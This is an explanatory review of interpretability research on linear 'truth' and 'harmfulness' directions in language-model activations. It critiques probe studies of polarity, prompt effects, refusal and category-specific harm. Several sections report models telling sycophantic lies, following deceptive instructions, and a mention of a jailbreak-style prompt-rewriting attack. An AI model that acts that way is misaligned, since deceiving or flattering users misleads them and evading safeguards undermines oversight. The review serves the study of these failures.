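When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parameters of a one-layer model on sequences that were 99% true, it memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches. A probe could read truth from the model's activations only after about 7,500 batches, when the truth signal emerged abruptly. The signal also emerged when 99.9% of the sequences were true, but not when all of them were. These results support the idea that a model must first learn the facts and then, if some of its training sequences are false, learns to compare its input with those facts.

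Evidence from real language models only partly fits the mechanism proposed by Ravfogel and colleagues. In LLaMA3-8B, the correct answer to a question about someone's language was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements to the model's activations made the correct answer more probable again, even after false sentences. In checkpoints from throughout Pythia-6.9B's training, memorization and the accuracy of truth probes both rose gradually and at overlapping times. The researchers found no sign there that normalization creates the truth direction. They present their mechanism as one possible way for the direction to form and think there are probably others.

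Their account also leaves two questions about a shared subspace open. Their sentences contain no negation, so a truth signal and a signal for a correct association are the same thing, and the experiment can't separate t_G from t_P. In the natural-language experiments, they trained each model on one type of fact at a time and left transfer between types for future work. The incentive would favour a signal shared by all topics, because a falsehood about the moon landing helps predict the next claim even if that claim isn't about space, but their experiments do not show that models form such a signal.

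### Truth directions in small models

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a July preprint by an independent researcher, repeats the polarity test in a model from another family, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each fact appears in four forms (affirmed and true, affirmed and false, negated and true, negated and false), as in the Bhopal table. A direction fitted to affirmed statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmed statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements.

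Bürger and colleagues' equation accounts for the reversal. The truth directions for affirmed and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. This cosine has the same sign as |t_G|² − |t_P|², so the polarity-sensitive vector t_P must be longer than t_G. If the two fitted truth directions are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G. Both models have this plane, but the relative lengths of t_G and t_P differ between them.

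Vicidomini also finds an axis using almost no labels. The method uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Subtracting one sentence's activation from the other's cancels most of what they share, and the axis is the direction along which these differences are largest over all the pairs. Swapping the two sentences reverses the sign of a difference but leaves the axis unchanged. One sentence in each pair must therefore be true, but the method doesn't need labels showing which one, apart from a single label at the end to settle which way the axis points. Someone still has to know the facts to write the pairs. Both sentences end in a full stop so that their last token is identical and the difference doesn't simply reflect the words "star" and "planet".

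On 45 pairs of common facts, all affirmed, this axis had an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a trained linear probe. Choosing the best layer can inflate such a figure, so Vicidomini repeated the procedure with the true and false labels randomly swapped within pairs, which gave an average AUROC of 0.588. On pairs that mixed affirmed and negated statements, however, the axis had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G, so using it as a truth detector on those pairs would misread one of the two polarities. The label-free results and two of the polarity results come from separate sets of statements, so the 0.938 doesn't measure how well the axis works on negated statements.

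Vicidomini's most ambitious claim is that one direction captures the truth of facts a model knows, while the truth of other facts is spread over many directions. Vicidomini infers this from the gap between the axis and the trained probe. The gap was 0.051 on the common facts, 0.062 on more obscure facts (of which the model could complete only 32%), and 0.203 on a mixture of the obscure facts and questions about popular misconceptions.

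There are two problems with this. First, the step from 0.051 to 0.062 is smaller than the sampling error that Vicidomini gives for a single AUROC, about 0.022. Across models, the gap is also supposed to shrink within each family as knowledge grows, but several of the figures go the other way:

| Model | Share of facts completed | Gap between probe and axis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.057 |
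| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.062 |
| Granite, 1B | 26% | 0.144 |
| Granite, 3B | 34% | 0.150 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B, base | 36% | 0.098 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.118 |

Second, a linear probe also reads a single direction. When it beats the label-free axis, this shows that the axis was not the best direction, for example because it ignores noise, but not that truth occupies more than one dimension. A better test would check whether adding a second direction improves on the best single one.

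The preprint has better evidence that truth directions vary with the kind of fact. Vicidomini fitted a separate axis to each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue, a product's manufacturer or the continent a place is on, in 14 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Within each model, the largest shared component of the 33 axes had between 2.7 and 12 times as much energy as the next one, so the axes have much in common. But some pairs of axes were more alike than others, and the pattern was similar across models. The cosines between axes were positively correlated for all 91 pairs of models, and the average correlation was 0.80 after correcting for measurement noise and leaving out kinds of fact on which the models performed poorly.

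A pooled axis, fitted to all the kinds together, can hide this variation. In an earlier experiment with eight kinds of fact, the pooled axis for a Qwen model had a cosine of 0.99 with the axis for continents, and the continents axis pointed the opposite way from the axes for languages. Vicidomini concludes that the kind with the largest and most consistent differences can dominate the pooled axis. The sentences in that experiment lacked the final full stop, so the words may have contributed to the result.

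## Where truth representations split

Most of the evidence for a general truth direction comes from statements like "The city of Bhopal is in India". This statement is true, a language model represents it as true, and a user who asks for a fact expects to hear something like it. A probe that fits such statements could therefore be tracking the truth, the model's belief or the user's expectation. Researchers have since tried cases where these three differ, or where the truth is harder to work out.

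### Correct and incorrect answers

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested probes on a model's own answers. They used seven sets of questions, on general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. A model such as Qwen2.5-7B answered each question, and another language model marked the answer against a reference. For each set, they trained a linear probe to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

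The probes for the general-knowledge sets worked on one another's data, but those for biology and arithmetic mostly worked only on their own. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Sparse probes, whose weights are mostly zero, used largely different entries of the activation, and most pairs overlapped by less than 15%. Probes trained on six sets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that set, and so did the best combination of the six separate probes. Azizian and colleagues conclude that language models have several geometries of truth that cannot be reconciled.

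"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for some of these results. A cosine of 0.5 is far above chance, and in the earlier idealised example, with classes four standard deviations apart, it would still give an AUROC of 0.92. The sparse probes are also weak evidence, because a sparse probe may keep only one of several entries that carry the same information. Azizian and colleagues also seem mistaken in inferring that the directions barely overlap because a probe trained on all seven sets did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. They reason that overlapping directions would interfere when added, but directions that overlap by pointing the same way reinforce each other. The failure on left-out sets is much stronger evidence that the directions differ.

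It is less clear that this failure concerns truth. A model that makes an honest mistake usually represents its wrong answer as true, so a probe for belief would not be expected to distinguish that answer from a correct one. The model's confidence might differ between the two, and Azizian and colleagues describe probes for wrong answers as measures of uncertainty. A model may well represent low confidence differently when it recalls a name than when it does a sum. Their result is evidence against a single signal for "this answer is wrong", but weaker evidence against the direction that Bürger and colleagues found using statements written by researchers.

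The newer *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even smaller cosines. It compares directions for correct answers to school science questions, biology exam questions and questions about popular misconceptions in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. No pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero. However, these are ordinary cosines, and Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosines were near zero even for probes that transferred almost perfectly.

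Probes generalize better when trained on more varied data. For *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions, was 82% accurate on that set but 54% accurate on eight others, where guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on 41 datasets from 14 tasks was 69% accurate on the three remaining tasks. Adding training data from the test datasets raised this to 79%. Variety mattered much more than quantity, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

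Liu and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign of a universal truthfulness hyperplane, a single linear boundary between correct and incorrect answers. But their probe used the outputs of many parts of the network at once, so the result does not establish a shared direction at any one layer. Some of their tasks also have little to do with truth, such as choosing the more sensible of two endings to a fictional story. A probe that works on both these tasks and factual questions may be detecting the answer a competent reader would expect.

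### Layers, prompts and difficult statements

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) returned to statements written by researchers and varied the layer, the prompt and the difficulty, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about a third. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional truth plane is a stage in the model's processing.

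This weakens the claim that truth has two dimensions but supports the general direction. It also fits the idea that the polarity-sensitive direction reflects a learned association.

The general truth direction does less well when checking a statement takes several steps. One test set has statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on similar statements about two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained usable information that the first probe missed. For arithmetic with three operations, even a probe trained and tested on the same kind of expression reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the expression was correct. The model probably had not worked out the answer by the last token, and so had no belief for a probe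 to detect.

The direction a truth probe finds can depend on the prompt, even for simple facts. Poulis and colleagues compared probes for simple factual statements presented alone with probes for the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". The two were nearly orthogonal, whereas probes for differently worded questions were closely aligned. Prompting for a judgement also improved how well probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred to facts about cities. Transfer was weak when the statements stood alone, but the average AUROC was 0.96 with the prompt. A model prompted for a judgement must prepare an answer, so part of the shared direction may represent the coming "yes" or "no".

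### Lies to please the user and lies on request

The broadest test comes from the truthfulness study by Ying and colleagues. They built datasets for five types of truth, and the first four had about 1,200 claims each:

| Type | Example of a true claim |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
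| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | A judgement that an action is or is not wrong |

A language model wrote the first four sets, along with false versions made in different ways, such as changing a number or swapping a name. Ying and colleagues then added two kinds of lie.

Sycophantic lying means giving the user's stated answer when the model would otherwise have given a different one. The examples come from Llama-3.3-70B, which first answered multiple-choice science questions. It then answered each question again with a biography of a supposed expert who stated an answer. If the model had first chosen A, the expert said D and the model switched to D, the reply counted as a lie. The honest comparison used the same question and biography, but the expert said A and the model answered A. Sycophantic lies made up 8.5% of cases.

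For the expectation-inverted statements, Ying and colleagues placed true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A user who writes this expects falsehoods, so the researchers counted the false statements as honest and the true ones as lies. The labels are debatable, but they separate literal truth from what the user expects.

Their results for Llama-3.3-70B were as follows.

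| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | The same dataset, new examples | above 0.95 |
| One of the five truth types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five truth types | about 0.28 |
| All datasets together | Each dataset | about as good as the best single-dataset probe |

Probes for each of the five truth types also worked well on the other four. This is the most surprising evidence for unity, because claims about Frodo and chemistry are true in different senses. The user's expectation could explain this result, since someone who asks about *The Lord of the Rings* expects the answer that fits the book.

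The 0.28 means the probe ranked a false ordinary statement as more honest than a true one 72% of the time, which is more informative than a result near 0.5. The probe was trained on data in which true statements counted as lies, so it seems to have learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

A simple model shows how a probe could mix up truth and expectation. Suppose an activation contains τt + eu, where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, e is +1 for expected statements and −1 for unexpected ones, and t and u are two directions. In ordinary factual data e always equals τ, so a probe learns the sum t + u. After the dishonesty prompt e is always −τ, so the t and u terms in the probe's score have opposite signs, as they did when probes trained on affirmed statements were tested on negated ones. The probe ends up near chance if t and u are about equally long. The model is incomplete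 because it implies that transfer either way should fall on the same side of chance, while the measured values were slightly above 0.5 one way and well below it the other.

There are at least two possible explanations for factual probes missing sycophantic lies. The model may represent its answer as false in a way that these probes don't detect. Or it may have come to believe the expert, in which case it was not lying and a good belief probe should find nothing. Ying and colleagues reduced the risk of the second by keeping only questions that the model first answered confidently or, in another version, correctly. The results were similar. But a model can reasonably give up a confident answer when a professor disagrees.

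The recovery on sycophantic lies after joint training is also hard to interpret, because in this dataset every lie follows an expert who disagreed with the model's first answer and every honest reply follows one who agreed. A probe could therefore separate lies from honest replies by detecting only the disagreement. Adding cases where the expert disagreed and the model kept its first answer would test this.

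### General, partly shared and specific directions

Ying and colleagues explain the mixed results with their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, which holds that a model has some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in only one, and some that work in several but not all. A probe trained on one domain may learn a mixture of these, which would explain why some probes fail on other domains.

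The researchers isolated the truth directions by iterative erasure. They trained a probe on all ten datasets, erased its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first probe's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on a scenario about insider trading, and the next few probes also did well on every dataset. The researchers then repeated the procedure on smaller groups of datasets, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional claims, and finally trained probes on each dataset separately. Most of the directions from this last stage worked well on their own dataset and were near chance on the others.

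The number of general directions is uncertain because erasing a probe's direction can leave some information about truth behind, as in the earlier toy example. Later probes may then recover the rest of the same feature. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not ideal for erasure. The specific directions are uncertain because, once the strongest shared directions are gone, a probe can rely on quirks in how a dataset was written. Testing on held-out examples does not catch this, because those examples have the same quirks.

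Ying and colleagues found evidence for partly shared directions using LEACE, the erasure formula that equalises the class averages. They erased the information about one truth type and trained new probes on the others. These probes still worked perfectly on their own type, but now transferred well to some types and failed on others. Which transfers failed depended on both the erased type and the training type. Either a single truth direction or wholly separate ones would have produced a simpler pattern.

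They also fitted a mathematical model that assigns a capacity to each group of domains, and it gave the most capacity to directions shared by three to six domains. However, the fit penalises total capacity, which biases it towards shared directions. One direction shared by six domains can account for transfer between 15 pairs but is penalised only once.

### Steering toward correct answers

Ying and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect what a model says, this time with Llama-3.1-8B. They took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured the logarithm of the correct answer's probability minus the logarithm of the wrong answer's. On average, steering along the domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05, and steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These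 changes correspond to a rise of about 5% and a fall of about 7% in the ratio of the two probabilities.

Both effects were small, and largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. Steering did almost nothing where the model initially favoured the wrong one. The specific directions mostly made wrong answers less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, with a larger increase for the wrong one.

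Ying and colleagues point out that the test may have put the general direction at a disadvantage. The questions test factual recall, which suits directions fitted to facts, while the general direction also has to cover sycophantic lies. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The experiment shows that the general direction works poorly for improving factual recall in this model, but it didn't test whether the direction can stop a model from telling users what they want to hear.

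### Post-training and sycophancy

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and give answers people like. Ying and colleagues found that models represent factual and sycophantic lies more similarly before post-training. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The researchers suggest that post-training moves the representations of sycophantic lies away from those of other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

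The pattern is suggestive, but it depends on how one trains the probes. In the Qwen models, the difference appeared only when Ying and colleagues used a stronger penalty on large probe weights. Even the base models' 0.74 is too low for reliable detection.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that a low overlap between directions does not necessarily mean separate mechanisms. Each attention layer has many units called heads, which add their outputs to the activation. Pandey ranked the heads in twelve models by how strongly their output differed between a user's correct and incorrect claims, and again by how strongly it differed between true and false statements. The two lists of top heads overlapped by 40–87%, with a median of 67%. By chance, they would share about one head. When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model agreed with users' false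 claims 81% of the time instead of 28%, but its accuracy in judging facts stayed at about 70%.

On this account, the model registers that the user is wrong and then agrees anyway. When users expressed opinions with no correct answer, many of the same heads were involved, but their output was nearly orthogonal to the direction for factual errors. Evidence that two tasks share a mechanism therefore does not establish that they share a truth direction, or vice versa.

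The two studies also recorded activations at different points. Pandey recorded them at the end of the prompt, so that probe measures how the model represents the user's claim. Ying and colleagues recorded them during the model's reply. A model could represent "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false more clearly when a user says it than when the model repeats it. That would reconcile the results, but neither study tested it.

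Pandey's results on training also make it less likely that the geometry causes the behaviour. The post-training update from Llama 3.1 to 3.3 cut sycophancy tenfold, while most of the shared heads remained. In two smaller models that Pandey trained to be less sycophantic, sycophancy fell by 93% and 46%, but transfer between the factual and sycophancy probes changed by less than 0.05 in AUROC. Developers may be able to change whether a model acts on its representation of an error without changing the representation much.

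### Deceptive instructions and role-play

A user can also tell a model to lie. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu et al., 2025) asked models to judge statements as "True" or "False" after a truthful, neutral or deceptive instruction. Llama-3.1-8B correctly judged 97% of simple affirmed statements after the neutral instruction and 10% after the deceptive one. Mistral-7B mostly ignored the deceptive instruction and was still right 92% of the time.

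Long and colleagues found that linear probes could predict the instructed verdict with all three prompts. They infer that the model keeps the factual information and that later layers swap the answer. But they trained separate probes for each prompt. With the deceptive prompt, the instructed verdict is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other, and its success can't show which one the model represents.

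They also broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Averaged over the statements, the features were nearly the same for truthful and neutral prompts but changed sharply for deceptive ones, especially in layers 10–16, with some switching on or off. Because these averages include both true and false statements, the change could reflect only the instruction to lie, rather than a change in whether the model represents a statement like "Bhopal is in India" as true.

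Fitting a direction in one context and testing it in another can distinguish these possibilities. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They fitted a factuality direction to correct and incorrect yes/no answers with no preceding conversation. They then tested it on new questions after a short exchange in which the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers. After a few turns, the incorrect answers scored higher on this direction than the correct ones. A direction for ethical answers also flipped.

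The direction may therefore have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the direction on data that included opposite-day questions, still labelled by the facts. The new direction still worked on opposite-day questions, but it flipped in some longer conversations. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness, and in another, an AI talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The flip affected answers to questions about the conversation's topic but not answers to general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum.

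The effect appeared even when Gemma was replaying conversations it had not written. In a scripted argument between two AIs over whether they were conscious, the direction swung back and forth as the speakers alternated. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a role cued by the conversation. If so, the direction tracks what the current character would consider true, which for most ordinary questions is what the model would say anyway.

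This account could cover the sycophantic case too, since a model that defers to an expert may be playing someone who agrees with the expert. It also complicates steering. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing activations along a fixed direction can have very different effects at different points in the same conversation.

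## Evidence that harm is represented by category

A truth probe trained on statements about cities usually works on statements about chemical elements, though it can fail when the context changes. Harm may be less unified, with a model representing a request for hate speech and a request for help with fraud as harmful along noticeably different directions. The main evidence comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which computed a harmfulness direction for each kind of harm.

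### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao and colleagues tried to distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. These models receive every request inside a template, which adds a few tokens after the instruction to mark the end of the user's turn. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the template, just before the reply begins. Removing the template's final tokens reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 refused from 96% to 59%.

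They then looked at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about options trading that contained the word "strangle". For each request, they checked whether the activation was closer to the average refused harmful request or to the average accepted harmless one. The activations grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and by refusal at the last token of the template. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words. The researchers also drew on XSTest for their harmless examples, so a shared style may have made the refused requests look somewhat closer to the harmless average.

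The harmfulness direction is the difference of means at the last token of the instruction, and the refusal direction is the difference of means at the last token of the template. Their cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1. To test whether the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed Qwen2's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", which is also how many refusals begin.

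The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token because it had almost no effect otherwise. Despite this difference between the interventions, the result for the harmfulness direction is good evidence that it influences whether a model judges a request to be harmful.

### Category directions in CatQA

CatQA is a dataset of harmful questions, with ten in each of 55 subcategories, which its creators grouped into broader categories. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each broad category, then averaged the cosines between each direction and the others of the same type. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the other harmfulness directions, while the corresponding refusal direction averaged 0.89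 with the other refusal directions. The harmfulness directions also differed by category in the other two models, clearly in Llama 3 and less so in Llama 2. The researchers suggest that more capable models distinguish kinds of harm more finely, although three models are too few to establish this.

Part of the gap between 0.6 and 0.89 may come from reading the activations at different token positions. The last token of the template is the same for every request, but instructions can end in different words. An activation at the end of an instruction may therefore contain more information about its last word and topic, which would lower the cosines between categories even if the model represented harm the same way in all of them.

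Steering gives more direct evidence. Zhao and colleagues subtracted a harmfulness direction from Qwen2's activations on requests involving hate, harassment or violence, and asked the model whether each request could cause harm. The table gives the share of "No" answers at the best layer for each direction.

| Direction subtracted | Share of "No" answers |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
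| Adult content | 100% |
| Average of all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

They conclude that harmfulness directions may be specific to a category. But the direction for adult content worked just as well as a category's own direction. Some of the differences may also come from the lengths of the vectors. Their formula adds each difference of means at its natural length, so a category whose requests lie closer to harmless ones has a shorter vector, which moves activations less. Averaging also shortens a vector. In the earlier example with eleven directions, the average vector moves an activation only 0.64 times as far along a category's direction as that category's own vector does. Steering with vectors of matched strength would show how much of the pattern remains.

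Results from a detector that Zhao and colleagues built also suggest that models represent harm by category. The detector labels a text harmful if its activation is closer, on average across layers, to the mean of some harmful examples than to the mean of some harmless ones. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught only 20–51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. After the researchers added a small number of examples from the dataset's own categories, such as 50 sexual texts, it caught 83–95%. One would expect this if each kind of harm had its own direction. But some of the improvement may have come from the form of the added examples, since many texts in this dataset are statements rather than instructions.

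The Llama 2 version caught 80–94% without extra examples, and the researchers suggest that its more similar harm directions help it generalize. A simpler explanation is that the detector labels most texts harmful, so it would catch most harmful ones however its model represents them. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and a chatbot, it classified only 35% of the safe texts as safe.

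### Harm directions during training

If directions for different kinds of harm diverge because a model learns to understand them differently, the divergence should appear during training. Researchers have checked this in Olmo 3 7B using 39 public checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), from the untrained model to the finished chat model. At each checkpoint, they computed a difference of means at layer 15 for seven categories of harm from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts. Each category had 1,000 prompts, far more than in CatQA, and the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions.

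The seven directions overlapped but remained distinct. Those for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons formed a fairly tight group. Hate speech and discrimination were further away, and privacy violations were furthest from the rest. The arrangement changed mostly in the first 100,000 training steps and was stable afterwards. Privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to a general harm direction when the model was trained to follow instructions, but privacy remained the outlier.

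Much of this arrangement was already visible before training. The first checkpoint has random weights, so it can't represent privacy violations as a distinct kind of harm, but it still turns different words into different activations. Its directions must therefore reflect the words and format of the prompts. A direction fitted to the untrained model separated harmful from harmless test prompts almost perfectly. When a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, the early AUROC fell to around 0.6–0.8 for some categories but stayed near 1 for violence and privacy.

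By contrast, the AUROC of a truth direction for statements about cities was not close to 1 at the earliest checkpoints and rose during training. This is probably because the true and false statements in such a dataset name much the same cities and countries in different combinations, so a statement's truth can't be predicted from its individual words. Harm datasets usually aren't balanced in this way.

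The result for the untrained model weakens the case for category-specific harm representations, because differences between the categories' prompts are enough to produce a similar pattern in a model that has learned nothing. Training could still have replaced that early pattern with a similar one that reflects meaning, so the result doesn't show that the finished model's harm directions are only about wording.

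### Why 55 probes seemed to share one direction

Shah and colleagues also used CatQA but reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Zhao and colleagues. They trained a probe for each of the 55 subcategories in Llama-3.1-8B. In every layer but one, a single component held at least 95% of the energy of the probe directions (effective rank K = 1). By the earlier calculation, 55 equally long and equally similar directions would need pairwise cosines of about 0.95 to reach that share. With a cosine of 0.6, the top component would hold only (1 + 54 × 0.6) / 55, or 61%, of the energy.

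The choice of model explains at most part of the disagreement. Shah and colleagues got a K of 1 on Qwen2 only at a lower share of the energy, which is closer to what Zhao and colleagues found. But Zhao and colleagues found clearly separated harm directions in Llama 3 as well.

The small samples could explain more of the similarity between the subcategory directions. Each probe learned to separate ten harmful prompts from a baseline of ten Alpaca prompts. Suppose the subcategories did not really differ from the baseline, and each direction were a difference of means computed from these samples. Each mean would contain a random error with expected squared length e. The directions for two subcategories would share only the baseline's error, so their dot product would be about e and their squared lengths about 2e, which gives a cosine of about 0.5.

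An error of this kind can't raise the cosines to 0.95, but real differences between the datasets could. A cosine of 0.95 requires the part that all the directions share to have 19 times the squared length of the part that is specific to each. CatQA consists of questions, while Alpaca is mostly general instructions, so every probe could partly learn this difference. Shah and colleagues also trained on all the tokens in a prompt. Words like "how" and "the" carry little information about the kind of harm, so from those tokens the probes could learn little more than the broad contrast between the two small sets of text.

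The top-scoring words fit this explanation. The researchers ranked words from 300 prompts in another dataset by their probe scores. The probe for weapons at layer 16 and the probe for data theft at layer 19 shared nine of their top ten words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". But the probes for data theft and for racial and ethnic hate, both at layer 19, shared none of their top ten, which is surprising if their directions are almost parallel.

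Unequal lengths might partly explain it, because Shah and colleagues computed K from the raw probe weights, which gave longer weight vectors more influence. But length alone probably doesn't explain it. If all 55 directions were perpendicular, one would have to be about 32 times as long as the others to hold 95% of the energy. More plausibly, the directions are moderately similar and also differ in length.

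Using probe weights instead of differences of means could raise or lower the cosines. In a fully trained probe, the weights on low-variance directions are nearly arbitrary, which lowers the cosines. But a logistic probe that starts near zero first moves along the difference of means, so a probe that stops early may stay close to it. Shah and colleagues trained for a fixed 100 passes through the data. They also probed the output of attention, and they acknowledge that their results apply only to that part of the model. Zhao and colleagues used the full activation.

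Apart from the shared direction, the probes differed in ways that had no obvious connection to kinds of harm. Grouping the probes by their weights produced groups that matched CatQA's broad categories no better than chance, with an average adjusted Rand index of about 0.0003 (0 is the expected value for random grouping and 1 is a perfect match). This is weak evidence against category-specific harm representations, because with ten prompts per subcategory, the differences between probes may have been mostly noise.

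The probes also generalized poorly. They averaged about 90% accuracy on held-out examples, but the combined probes averaged only 65% on math problems and a different set of harmful requests. The held-out test was also weak. A 10% test split of ten prompts contains only one prompt, unless the researchers split the data by token, in which case the probes were trained on other tokens from the same prompts.

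Steering with the top component did change behaviour, raising Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 89% to as much as 100%. It also cut the success rate of an attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get past a model's safeguards from 94% to 50% in Llama, but the rate stayed at 100% in Qwen2. These results seem to conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that subtracting a harmfulness direction made the model treat requests as harmless, which should make it more likely to answer. Shah and colleagues also subtracted their direction but got safer answers. Their direction may track something else, such as the subject matter of harmful text. It may also have pointed away from harm, since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so subtracting it could have pushed the activations toward harm.

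### Separating harm from topic

The studies of CatQA and of Olmo compared each kind of harm mainly with general harmless requests, so their directions mix harm with topic. As an earlier example showed, this alone can bring the cosines down to 0.6, the average for hate, harassment and violence in Qwen2. To see which measurements could reveal the mixture, suppose the average activation for category k is

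μ_k = b + h + t_k

Here b is the average for general harmless requests, h is a single harm direction of length 1, and t_k is the part due to the topic. The topic vectors are perpendicular to h and to one another, and each has squared length 2/3.

The difference of means for category k is then h + t_k. Harm makes up 60% of its squared length of 5/3, so the differences for any two categories have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

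Now suppose that topic has no effect, but each category has its own harm direction g + u_k, where g and u_k have the same lengths and angles as h and t_k. The differences of means are identical to those in the first example, so no analysis of these data could distinguish the two cases. Adding harmless requests on the same topics could distinguish them. In the first case, the average of the harmless requests is b + t_k, and subtracting it leaves h for every category. In the second case, the average is b, and subtracting it leaves g + u_k, which differs between categories.

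| Measurement | One harm direction plus topics | Harm directions that differ by category |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, using general harmless requests | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cosine, using harmless requests on the same topic | 1 | 0.6 |
| Effect of steering with another category's direction, relative to the category's own | 1 | 0.6 |

The last row assumes that the model's judgement depends only on how far the activation lies along the relevant harm direction. Under that assumption, Zhao and colleagues' steering results favour separate directions, because the direction for political campaigning was much less effective than the one for hate, harassment and violence.

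A single harm direction could still explain this if some requests are more harmful than others. If the harm component for political campaigning were a third as long as the others, steering with its direction would move the judgement only a third as far, and its cosine with the other directions would be 0.29. A shorter component is plausible because a request for campaign material is usually less harmful than a request for incitement to violence.

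Bürger and colleagues avoided this problem for truth by subtracting topic means. Every question in CatQA is harmful, so doing the same there would remove the harm along with the topic. Researchers would first need harmless questions about weapons, fraud and hate speech that resemble the harmful ones.

XSTest offers a partial check because its harmless prompts contain words that often appear in harmful ones. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted harm directions using 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. These directions separated three sets of harmful prompts from XSTest's harmless ones with AUROCs of 0.975–0.998, averaged over 12 small models. The directions therefore respond to more than alarming vocabulary. But this tests one general harm direction, so it doesn't show whether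 the category directions would coincide after subtracting same-topic harmless prompts.

### Harm probes on new data

Poor transfer between datasets seems like evidence that harm has no common direction. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmful training prompts came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca. The table gives the range over seven models and both training sets.

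| Test data | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the training datasets | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly (all harmless) | 79–95% |
| HarmBench (all harmful) | 0–31% |
| AdvBench (all harmful) | 0.4–43% |

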